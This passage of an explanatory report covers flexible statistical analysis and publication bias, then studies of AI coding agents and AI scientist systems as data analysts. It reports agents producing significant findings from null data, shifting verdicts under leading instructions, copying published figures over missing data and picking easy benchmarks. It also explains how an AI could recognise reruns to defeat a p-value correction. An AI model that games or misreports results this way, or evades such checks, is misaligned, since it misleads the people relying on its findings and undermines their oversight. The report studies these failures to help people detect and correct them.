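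Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be for the same number of independent tests. Testing two measures and their average would give a 14% chance if the three tests were independent. Simmons and colleagues got 9.5% because the measures were correlated, which is about what two independent tests would give. By the same reckoning, their four choices together raise the chance about as much as 18 independent tests would.

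Chemists who know how many tests they ran can compensate by dividing the significance threshold by that number. With 20 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, which brings the overall false-positive rate back to about 5%. Simmons and colleagues don't think this solves the wider problem of flexible analysis, because nobody can say how many analyses a researcher might have tried.

### Stopping when the result looks good

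Adding tubes until the result is significant makes a false positive more likely, even though collecting more data usually improves a study. If the claim is false, the p-value rises and falls as readings come in, and at any given moment it has a 5% chance of being below 0.05. A researcher who checks often and stops the first time it falls below 0.05 will report a significant result, although the p-value might well have risen again with the next few readings.

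In the simulations, a researcher who started with ten observations per group and tested after every new one, up to a limit of 50, got a false positive 22% of the time. Testing after every ten new observations lowered the rate to 14%. Starting with 20 observations and testing after every new one gave 16%. Without an upper limit, the chance of a false positive approaches 100%. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. A robotic laboratory could check its results this way after every tube with almost no extra effort.

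The chemists can look at their data as often as they like if they correct for the repeated looks. One way is to set a stricter threshold at each look, as statisticians developed for medical trials. Another is to stop only when the likelihood ratio reaches a high value, such as 20. If the chemists fix both hypotheses beforehand, a false claim has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often they look.

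### Selection with a single analysis

A researcher can have the same problem after running only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that the researcher might have chosen a different test if the data had come out differently.

Suppose the chemists heat both enzymes at five temperatures, look at the plot, and test the difference only at the temperature where the mutant's advantage is largest. If the readings are equally precise at all five, this test passes exactly when at least one of five tests would have passed, so the false-pass rate is 23% rather than 5%. The chemists can still truthfully say they ran one test and always expected the mutant to do better.

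Gelman and Loken found examples in published papers. One paper reported that arm size predicted opposition to redistributing wealth more strongly among men of high socioeconomic status than among other men. In the American sample, the difference wasn't significant on the full questionnaire, but became significant after the researchers dropped two questions whose answers were poorly correlated with the rest. Poor correlation is a good reason to drop a question, but if the result had been significant on the full questionnaire, the researchers might never have looked for unreliable questions.

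The psychologist Daryl Bem claimed to have evidence that students could foresee where an erotic picture would appear on a screen. When he faced similar criticism, he replied that he had stated his hypothesis in advance. Gelman and Loken accept that he had, but answer that a hypothesis in words allows many different statistical tests. For example, if the students had done worse than chance on the erotic pictures, that could also have supported the theory, because arousal might have interfered with their foresight.

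A p-value depends on how often data that didn't occur would have looked at least as extreme, so it is valid only if the researcher would have analysed those data in the same way. A study can therefore be faulted for analyses that nobody ran, which makes the problem hard to detect. If the enzyme company kept a log of every calculation the AI made, the log would show a search through 50 analyses, but if the AI ran only one test, the log wouldn't show that it had picked that test after looking at the plot.

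### The same data in many hands

In a many-analysts study, independent teams test one hypothesis on the same data. The teams usually have little to gain from any particular answer, so their disagreements show how much results can vary with honest choices of analysis. An analyst who wanted a particular answer could choose from the same range of analyses to favor it.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 players and 3,147 referees and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found that they were, nine found no significant difference, and none found a significant difference in the other direction. Every team took into account the number of games played, but the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors,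 such as a player's position or height.

Each team reported an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. That range overstates the disagreement, since 26 of the 29 estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.48, and the team that reported 2.93 gave a confidence interval from 0.11 to 79. Still, someone who wanted a significant result, or wanted to avoid one, could have found an analysis among the 29 that did so. Expert review might not have exposed the choice, because the analyses that other teams rated highly had nearly the same median (1.31) as those with lower ratings (1.28).

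Two later projects used more teams. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues asked 70 teams to test nine hypotheses about which brain areas would be active, using the same scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. No two teams processed the scans the same way, and on average a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis. In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported on 73 teams that used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the teams' more than 1,200 statistical models showed that immigration significantly reduced support, about a sixth showed that it significantly increased support, and the rest showed no significant effect.

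Whether analysts tend to find what they already believe matters for an AI that tests its own answer. In the red-card project, the correlation between a team leader's initial belief and the team's final estimate was only 0.14. But with 29 teams, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.25 to 0.49, so a substantial bias is still possible. Leaders' beliefs at the end of the project correlated more strongly with their teams' estimates, at 0.41, which Silberzahn and colleagues interpret as analysts changing their minds in response to the evidence.

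The immigration project suggests the opposite. George Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed its results and found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects of immigration on support for social policies, while teams opposed to it tended to report more negative ones. The teams arrived at these results by choosing different models. Their opinions were not randomly assigned, so something else about the teams might explain part of the pattern. But people hold strong views on immigration, and probably few analysts cared as much about red cards. An answerer that strongly favours its own claim would therefore probably be more like the immigration teams than the red-card analysts.

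### Vague questions and weak analyses

Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the questions. *One data set, many analysts* gives the red-card project as an example of a question that sounds clear but doesn't specify which players it is about or whether to adjust for league or position. A team that wants the overall difference in red cards between dark-skinned and light-skinned players shouldn't adjust for position, but a team that wants to know whether referees discriminate probably should, because defenders and forwards commit different fouls.

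Some of the choices also look like mistakes. Six teams adjusted for goals scored, but a red card may affect that number, because a player who is sent off has less time to score. When the question is specifically about discrimination and the analyst leaves out factors that a red card could affect, hundreds of models of the same data give a much narrower range of answers.

The organisers of these projects may also have picked unusually difficult data. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) partly addresses this by using a random sample of 100 published studies, stratified to cover different fields. For each study, at least five analysts tested one claim on the original data. Of the 504 reanalyses by 457 analysts, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

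All the analysts agreed with the original study for 34 of the 100 claims. If each analyst had independently had a 74% chance of agreeing, all five would have agreed for about 22 claims. The difference suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis, while others depend heavily on who analyzes them.

The same project gives some support to the complaint about vague questions. Experiments usually leave analysts fewer choices, and reanalyses of experiments reached the original conclusion 82% of the time, compared with 69% for observational studies. The project gives less support to the idea that incompetent analysts caused the disagreement. Analysts who gave their own expertise high ratings disagreed with the original studies about as often as the others did. Peer reviewers' ratings of the analyses didn't explain the disagreement either.

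The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median standardised effect of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, although some of the analysts may have wanted to find something new. The analysts had also seen the original papers, which could have led them to choose analyses closer to the published ones.

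The critics are probably right that clearer questions would have removed much of the spread. But a vague question can also benefit the AI that answers it. "The mutant survives heat better" doesn't specify the temperature, the heating time or what to measure, and if the AI settles these after the readings arrive, it has three more choices it can make in its answer's favour. The chemists can prevent this by specifying all three before they heat any tubes. Fixing the whole analysis in advance would stop the AI from choosing an analysis by its result, but Silberzahn and colleagues point out that 29 teams with 29 fixed plans would still have got different answers.

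### Results that never appear

Researchers can also choose which finished studies to publish. Outsiders usually can't tell how many go unpublished, but a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to give the FDA the results of its trials, including the disappointing ones. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with what journals had published.

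The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, and three were published as negative. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, although the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' average effect also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

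In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Half of the 30 trials were positive, and journals reported seven of the other 15 as negative. That is much better than three out of 36 in the earlier comparison, but someone reading only the journals still couldn't tell that half the trials had failed.

Most fields have no equivalent of the FDA's files, so researchers have to estimate what is missing. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to classify the abstracts of about 40,000 statistical articles in political science published since 2010. They found that 94% of the abstracts reported at least one statistically significant result and fewer than 2% reported only null (non-significant) results.

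To work out how many null results there should be, Briggs and colleagues assume that 75% of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time, and that 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out significant. The share of tests that give a null result is then

1 − 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.80

If each study runs five independent tests, and each test has an 80% chance of a null result, about a third of studies (0.80⁵ ≈ 33%) should have only null results to report. The share is higher if the tests within a study are correlated.

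Under these assumptions, a study with only null results has about a 4% chance of being published with any of them in its abstract. The figure depends on guesses about how many hypotheses are true and how sensitive the tests are. Some articles may report null results in the text but not in the abstract. Even so, Briggs and colleagues found strong selection under every set of assumptions they considered reasonable.

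Briggs and colleagues cite a study of social science experiments run through a shared programme, in which null results often went unpublished because nobody wrote them up. Editors may therefore be responsible for fewer unpublished null results than one might expect. If the AI that answers the question also writes the report, it too controls whether null results are written up.

### When silence is informative

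Replication Index notes that if journals publish only significant results, significance no longer helps a reader tell a true finding from a false one. A reader could learn something from the missing results only by knowing which tests were run.

Suppose the AI tells the company about every pass and none of the failures. As before, 30% of its claims are true, and a test passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The company hears nothing about a heat test on a new mutant. If it knows that the AI ran the test, it can infer that the claim failed, but if it isn't sure, the claim may have failed or the test may never have been run.

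| Chance that the AI ran the test | Probability of the claim after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 0% | 30% |

The AI can take advantage of the company's doubt about whether it ran the test. If the company is certain that the AI ran it, the company treats silence as a failure, so the AI gains nothing by hiding a failed result. If the company thinks there is only a 10% chance that the AI ran the test, hiding a failed result leaves the claim almost as credible as before.

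The same applies to the passes that the company does hear about. If the AI reports one pass and the company believes it ran only one test, the probability of the claim rises to 87%. If the company knows that the AI ran three independent tests, it can infer from the same report that the other two failed, and the probability drops to 23%, which is lower than before any testing.

In the model by Arieli and Stewart, the buyer allows correctly for hidden tests because she knows how many tests the seller runs on average and how the seller chooses which to show. The company would need similar knowledge about its AI, beyond the fact that it sometimes hides failures.

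Simmons and colleagues propose requiring researchers to list everything they measured and every condition they ran, and to begin each list with "only", as in "participants reported only their age and gender". A researcher who left something out would then be making a false statement, which could end a career, rather than just omitting an inconvenient detail. Simmons and colleagues concede that this doesn't reveal entire studies that go unpublished, and that it won't stop someone willing to lie.

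The threat to a career may not deter an AI, so the company needs someone else to count the tests. For heat tests, the chemists can keep the supply of enzyme themselves and record how many tubes leave the freezer. They can't count analyses this way when the AI runs them on its own computer, where it could try a thousand versions before anyone asks for the result.

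## AI agents as data analysts

An AI that analyses data has the same freedom as a human analyst and can use it far more quickly. Researchers have started to measure how AIs use that freedom by studying coding agents, which are language models that can open files, write and run programs, and use the output to decide what to try next. Agents are easier to study than people in one way, because a researcher can give the same agent the same data a hundred times and change a single sentence of the instructions. The agents in these studies had no earlier answer of their own, and were testing other people's hypotheses or looking for something to report. The instructions therefore have to stand in for any interest an AI might have in defending its own answer.

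### One compelling finding

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme that had no effect on anyone. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them in the programme, and nine outcomes, such as earnings and distress, at 6 and 12 months. The researchers told each AI agent that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. The agent had to use a standard kind of regression, but it could choose which outcome to analyse, which participants to include and the exact form of the regression.

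| Model | Main finding significant | Tests counted in the report (median) | Significant findings disowned in the opening | Significant and not disowned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 54% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 65% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 18% | 72% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 1% | 97% |

If analysts ran only one analysis, fixed in advance, the first column would show about 5%. If the 18 outcomes were independent, an analyst who tested each one once and reported the best would get a significant result about 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Outcomes such as working hours and earnings rise and fall together, which lowers that chance, so the higher rates probably came from a wider search through subgroups and models.

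The agents' programs worked correctly. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran such programs on new data with no effects, 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about the rate expected by chance. The false findings came from the choice of which program to report. They also occurred with real data: when the researchers randomly assigned a sham treatment in data from three published economics studies, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 attempts.

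Three of the four agents corrected for multiple tests in nearly every report with a significant finding, and Luna did so in 58%. But none of them ever returned the corrected p-value as the finding. The main difference between the two Claude models and the others was that more than half of the Claude models' significant reports began by saying that the finding failed a correction or could be chance. The last column of the table excludes reports that began this way. By that measure, Opus's reports were misleading about a quarter of the time and Luna's almost always.

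These rates are for agents that could report anything they found. When chemists ask about one mutation and one property, an AI has fewer possible findings to choose from, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often a particular false claim would pass.

### Neutral and leading instructions

Asking an agent for a compelling result already pushes it toward finding one. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) varied the strength of that push. Two Claude models and two Qwen models ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets: the red-card data, a trial of AI help for programmers, and American election surveys. Of the five versions of the instructions, one was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible, one called it plausible, one asked the agent to look for supporting results within normal practice, and one openly encouraged a search similar to p-hacking.

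Agents given the fifth version supported the hypothesis far more often than agents who were told it was implausible. The gap was 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible, without asking for a search, made only a modest difference.

Bertran and colleagues told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, so vagueness about the question can't explain much of the spread in the agents' estimates, though critics blame it for much of the spread among human teams. In the election surveys, the agents tested whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their ideology more closely, and their estimates ranged from negative to positive.

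An AI auditor read the full record of each run, rejected those with invented results or serious errors of method, and passed the other 67%. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder versions of the instructions and 53% to 57% under the two that asked for support. The audit caught a good deal, but the instructions still shifted the results among the runs that passed. An answerer allowed to retry would also get past such an audit fairly easily. If 43% of attempts pass and the attempts are independent, there is an 81% chance that at least one of three passes.

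The models in that study date from 2025, and some of this behaviour has changed since. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jiacheng Miao and colleagues in which agents played analysts with strong views on immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant effect in the direction of their assigned views. None of the agents using Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did. But when asked for a compelling finding, GPT-6-Luna found something significant in 97 of 99 empty datasets. Giving a recent agent an opinion seems to affect its findings much less than asking it for a certain kind of result.

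The wording of the request matters too. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Sonnet 5.5 data about the minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling result. It declined to lead with one in 97% of runs, explaining in one run that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. When asked for a compelling and defensible finding that a team could build on, the same model reported a significant effect of a useless programme 74% of the time. The datasets also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits earlier research summarised in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026). In that research, agents behaved consistently under ordinary instructions but became easier to steer when the instructions presented trying different statistical models as a valid way to explore the data.

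### Estimates and verdicts

An agent can also reach the answer somebody wants without changing its analysis much. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, divide an analysis into two layers. The design layer covers the choices that produce the estimates, such as the sample, the measure and the statistical model. The verdict layer is the rule that turns those estimates into a conclusion, and an honest report of the result. If the enzyme company's AI compares mutant and parent at six temperatures, the comparisons are part of the design layer, and the rule that the claim passes if the mutant outperforms the parent at four or more is part of the verdict layer.

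In one experiment, two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, received the data from the 73-team immigration project and its hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the whole study 20 times under each of three instructions.

| Instruction | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
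| The same, from an analyst who believes it | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the defensible results that best fit it | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The estimates changed little when Claude Code changed its verdict. The average share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. Under the neutral instruction, about ten of the roughly 53 models Claude Code fitted per run already gave significantly negative estimates, so it could support the hypothesis just by giving those ten more weight than the rest.

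Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mostly to plans that lacked a rule for what would count as support. Under the neutral instruction, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included such a rule, for example that at least four of six outcomes be significantly negative. Under the instruction to select, 8 of 20 did. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule written beforehand fell from 10 to 2. Among runs without a rule, at least 10 of 12 found support under the instruction to select, compared with 2 of 9 under the neutral instruction.

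Judging by their own counts, this seems to be only part of the explanation. Under the neutral instruction, only two runs found support, and neither had a rule. Under the instruction to select, 18 runs found support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule found support. Having a rule therefore protected the verdict under the neutral instruction but hardly at all under the instruction to select. In three runs, Claude Code visibly loosened its criterion. In one of these it set a rule after the results were in, and in another it did not use the test that its own plan called for. In the other runs, the agent may simply have written an easy rule, because it had read the instruction before it made its plan. A rule for the verdict therefore gives much more protection if someone other than the agent writes it.

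Codex changed its verdict much less. Alizadeh and colleagues also conclude that the instruction didn't steer its choice of models, citing a fall in its share of significantly positive estimates from 15.8% to 5.0%. That seems an odd reason, because positive estimates count against the hypothesis, and an agent steered by the instruction would tend to produce fewer of them. The fall could be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the instruction had no effect.

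The finding that verdicts can shift while estimates stay much the same comes from one agent, one dataset and 20 runs per instruction. Claude Code was also doing roughly what it was asked, so its 18 verdicts reflect obedience as well as bias. The result still matters to anyone who plans to check an AI's work by recalculating its numbers, because Claude Code's numbers would have looked much the same under all three instructions.

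### What agents do when nobody leans on them

With neutral instructions, the same two agents did fairly well. They supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% and 15% of runs, compared with 11% of human teams (8 of 72). On the questions about jobs, unemployment and income differences, Alizadeh and colleagues couldn't distinguish either agent's estimates from those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. Both agents' estimates differed from the teams' on a scale combining all the questions. Claude Code's also differed on housing and health, and Codex's on old age.

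The agents didn't reach their results by copying the human analyses, since no agent's model matched any human team's model on all 174 coded decisions. But the agents could search the web, where the human results had been public for years, so they may have known roughly what to expect. Agreement with the human teams also doesn't show that the estimates are right.

Agents can follow someone else's analysis even more reliably. In the study by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, Claude Code received the original data and programs from 54 social science papers and reproduced 93% of 221 results. Codex reproduced 62%, partly because it often couldn't get old programs to run. Ten of the 221 tasks had missing data or code, and both agents correctly reported in every run that those results couldn't be reproduced.

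The researchers then gave the agents the published paper, which contained the expected results. On the ten impossible tasks, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, and the agents tended to copy the published figure instead of reporting that the data were missing. When the researchers also asked for results close to the published ones, Claude Code scored 70% and Codex 60%. Claude Code's entire drop in accuracy therefore came from seeing the paper, while most of Codex's came after the added request. These percentages are rough because each agent ran the ten tasks only three times. But an AI that analyses a test of its own answer always knows the expected result, even if its instructions are neutral.

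### Correcting a p-value by rerunning the agent

Researchers can easily wipe an AI agent's memory and see what it would have done with slightly different data, which is impossible with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues use these reruns to correct the p-value that an agent reports. Their method has five steps.

1. Keep the program that produced the agent's final result, along with its p-value, *u*.
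2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each much smaller than the whole.
3. Run the saved program on every subsample, and sort the subsamples into those where it gives a p-value of *u* or less and those where it gives a larger one.
4. Give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, and count how often they settle on the same analysis.
5. Work out how much likelier the agent is to choose that analysis when the result looks good than it is overall, and multiply *u* by that ratio.

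The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If there is no effect and the analysis was fixed in advance, the chance of a p-value of *u* or less is simply *u*. The company, however, only sees this analysis when the agent has chosen to report it, so it needs the chance of such a p-value among those cases:

chance of *u* or less, given that the agent chose the analysis = *u* × (chance of choosing it when the p-value is *u* or less) ÷ (chance of choosing it overall)

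If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whatever the result, the ratio is 1 and the p-value remains valid. If the agent chooses it more often when the result looks good, the ratio is above 1.

In one example, an imaginary pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding for a policy brief. Luna ran one regression for each of six questions about welfare. All six estimates were negative, and Luna reported the clearest result, that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed (p = 0.0123). This finding did not support the client's position. In its log, Luna described the other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

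The reruns suggest otherwise. Fresh copies of Luna chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 subsamples where that analysis gave a p-value of 0.0123 or less (15.8%), and on 32 of 500 where the p-value was larger (6.4%). The overall chance of choosing it is therefore 0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064 = 0.0652. The ratio is 0.158 ÷ 0.0652, or 2.42, so the corrected p-value is 0.0123 × 2.42, or about 0.03, which is still significant. If Luna had reported a p-value of 0.03 and the ratio had been the same, the corrected value would have been about 0.07, which is not significant at the usual threshold.

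Another experiment shows why readers can't tell from the reported analysis alone how much to correct its p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues told Luna to follow one of three fixed rules, and on the full data each rule led to the same regression, with a p-value of 0.026. The first rule was to report that regression whatever it showed, and the corrected p-value stayed at 0.026. The second was to report whichever of 108 regressions was most negative, which gave 0.035. The third was to report the first rule's regression if it was negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative, which gave 0.366. Exact calculations for the last two rules gave 0.038 and 0.350, close to the values from the reruns.

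In the 99 usable trials where the employment programme had no effect, the correction cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5%. It also made real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance found the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test confirmed Luna's finding 49% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

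The agents' own corrections for multiple tests are a poor substitute for the rerun method. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the rerun method gave 0.053. In reruns on subsamples, the model counted anywhere from 6 to 194 tests, so the size of its correction depended heavily on how much it happened to search in each run.

### An agent that kept one analysis

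The best evidence that an agent can choose an analysis without favoring good results comes from the same minimum-wage data, taken from a study of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its original analysis 90.2% of the time when the result looked good and 90.4% when it didn't. GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis 12.6% of the time when the result looked good and 7.2% when it didn't.

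The original study's name appeared in 19% of Sonnet's reruns, so the model might have been reproducing a memorised analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test with disguised data, and the ratio was 1.01. But the same model found effects of a useless programme 74% of the time, so its restraint doesn't carry over from one task to another.

Luna's choices also show why this kind of selection is hard to catch by reading the analyses. Its copies picked a given method of measuring employment, or of allowing for differences between restaurant chains, at least twice as often when that method gave the most significant result. Yet two stronger AI models that reviewed the analyses without seeing the results judged 99.5% of them sound. No single analysis showed that the agent would have chosen differently if the result had been less significant.

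### Where the correction stops working

The correction accounts only for the choice among analyses that would each have been valid if fixed in advance. If the parent enzyme is stale, that fault affects every analysis of the readings. An agent that always picked the same analysis would then get a ratio of 1, and the correction would leave its misleading p-value unchanged.

The method also needs an agent that chooses the same analysis reasonably often. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, no rerun chose the original analysis, so the ratio could not be calculated, and Gunsilius and colleagues treat such a finding as not significant. Narrower instructions help because they give the agent fewer analyses to choose from. The instructions also have to stay fixed. If the chemists dislike the first result and ask the AI to look again, they introduce their own selection, which rerunning the agent can't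 measure.

The method also assumes that the agent favors good results at least as strongly in a small subsample as in the full sample. An effect that is visible in 2,000 people and influences the agent's choice may not be visible in 200, and the correction will then be too small no matter how many reruns the company pays for. A laboratory with a dozen tubes has too few to subsample.

The condition that Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent" is the hardest to meet when the AI that gave the answer might be steering the results. The agent has to describe truthfully which analysis it did, and each fresh copy then judges whether its own analysis matches the original. For their weaker model, they had a stronger one check those judgements on the minimum-wage data. They also hid every sign that a rerun was a rerun. In early trials, they had left the original sample size in the description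 of the data, and the agents noticed the mismatch and spent part of their time trying to explain it. An AI trying to get its claim to pass could use such a clue to recognise a rerun, then choose the same analysis every time to keep the ratio at 1.

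## AI systems that design, run and review their own studies

An AI scientist system needs far less help than the coding agents that searched for compelling findings, which still got their data from somebody else. It is software built on language models that proposes a hypothesis, designs and runs the experiments, and writes up the results. It may also review its own paper. If the enzyme company used one with a robotic laboratory, the system could make every choice in the heat test, from the control to the conclusion.

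### The AI Scientist

The best-known system of this kind is The AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI with several universities. It does research on machine learning, where the experiments run entirely on computers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases of the system's work.

1. The system proposes ideas within a topic that people give it, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It searches the literature and drops ideas that are too close to published work.
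2. It writes a first working program, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. It tries many versions at each stage, and a language model picks which to develop further, partly by how well they performed.
3. It turns its notes and plots into a paper.
4. An Automated Reviewer, also built on a language model, writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

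In one mode, people supply a program that reproduces a well-known method, which gives the system a baseline. In the more open-ended mode, the system writes the baseline itself. Choosing a strong baseline takes expertise that human researchers often lack, as McGreivy and Hakim found with fluid simulations.

Lu and colleagues used the open-ended mode to produce three papers for a workshop, a small meeting attached to a major machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that an AI had produced some of the 43 papers, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. That paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that hadn't worked.

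Acceptance by the workshop is weaker evidence of good research than it may sound. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three average papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance if the decisions were independent. People also selected promising work at every stage, and they chose the final three papers because they fit the topic, had working code and were correctly formatted. Lu and colleagues concluded that none of the three would have met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of papers.

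### Robin

Robin, a system from the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse, looks for drugs to treat diseases, and people carry out its laboratory experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system a disease to work on, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin read about 150 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. A language model compared the resulting experimental plans in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked plan was to look for drugs that help a layer of cells behind the retina swallow debris.

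Robin then proposed 30 existing drugs, and the scientists tested its top five. They uploaded the measurements, and Robin's analysis program found that one drug, Y-27632, increased swallowing. Robin used this result to suggest more drugs. The scientists tested ten drugs in the second round, and the best was ripasudil, which works in the same way as Y-27632 and which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

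In their announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) describe the intellectual framework as entirely AI-driven. According to the paper, though, people made some of the experimental decisions. Robin suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensitive eye cells, but the scientists used beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, because the beads were available. Robin doesn't write detailed protocols, so people also had to work out much of the procedure.

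| Choice | The AI Scientist at the workshop | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Question | People set the theme, the system chose the hypothesis | People named the disease, Robin chose the mechanism and proposed the drugs |
| Experiment | The system | Robin chose the type of test, people changed the material and set the doses |
| Control | The system | Cells given only the solvent, probably chosen by people |
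| Success criterion | The system | Robin chose what to measure |
| Analysis | The system | Robin, following a prompt from people |
| Results to report | The system wrote the papers, people chose three | Robin made the main figures, people wrote the paper |
| Judge | The Automated Reviewer, then the workshop's reviewers | Robin, with a human analysis as a check |

Solvent alone is a sensible control for testing whether a drug has any effect. The comparison between the two drugs is weaker because the scientists used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, and, as in the trials of antipsychotics, the dose could affect which drug appears better. They chose the highest suitable dose they found in the literature for each drug. Ghareeb and colleagues say that a definitive comparison would require testing more doses.

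The human check of the analysis also mattered, because Robin's program calculated that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. The scientist also corrected for background light, but that proved minimal, so it probably doesn't explain the fourfold gap. Both analyses found an increase, so the verdict was the same, but it would have differed if the success criterion had been a doubling. Robin can run its analysis ten times and look for a consensus, which evens out random differences between runs but doesn't correct a mistake repeated in all ten.

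The experiment also tested only a small part of the claim. Robin had found a paper in which Y-27632 improved swallowing in cells from human donors, so a similar effect from a related drug was a fairly safe prediction. The riskier claim is that ripasudil would help patients keep their sight, and swallowing by cells in a dish is only a surrogate for that. The version published in *Nature* in May 2026 adds tests in cells grown from human retinal stem cells, which makes the evidence more relevant to patients. According to Nature Asia, the researchers caution that such treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

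### Four tests on an invented task

Robin and the workshop papers show that these systems can complete a study, but not whether they make fair choices along the way. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested this on The AI Scientist v2, the open-ended version, and on Agent Laboratory, a similar system meant to assist human researchers.

The researchers invented a puzzle so that it couldn't have appeared in the language models' training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted only if it satisfies a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to treat the puzzle as a research problem, develop a program that predicts whether each row is accepted, and write a paper about it.

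Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train a program on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to see how well the chosen version handles new examples.

Luo and colleagues tested how AI research systems choose benchmarks, which are standard datasets for comparing methods. They offered each system 20 benchmarks, disguised by random names and ranging from easy to extremely hard, and asked it to pick four. When they showed The AI Scientist v2 the best previous score on each benchmark, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without those scores, 18.0% did, close to the 20% expected by chance. Difficulty had little effect on Agent Laboratory's choices. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four benchmarks on the list.

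It isn't clear that The AI Scientist was trying to choose easy benchmarks. A high previous score means a benchmark is easy, but it also leaves less room for improvement. The instructions also asked it to justify its choice partly by how well the benchmarks matched "your algorithm's strengths", which could lead any researcher to choose favourable benchmarks. Still, an enzyme company would have reason to worry about either habit. If an AI picks the heating temperature because it comes first on a list, the test may be weak even though nobody intended it.

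To check whether the systems looked at the test answers, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of those answers. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest that it had seen the test answers. The researchers found no sign of this in 20 runs of each system.

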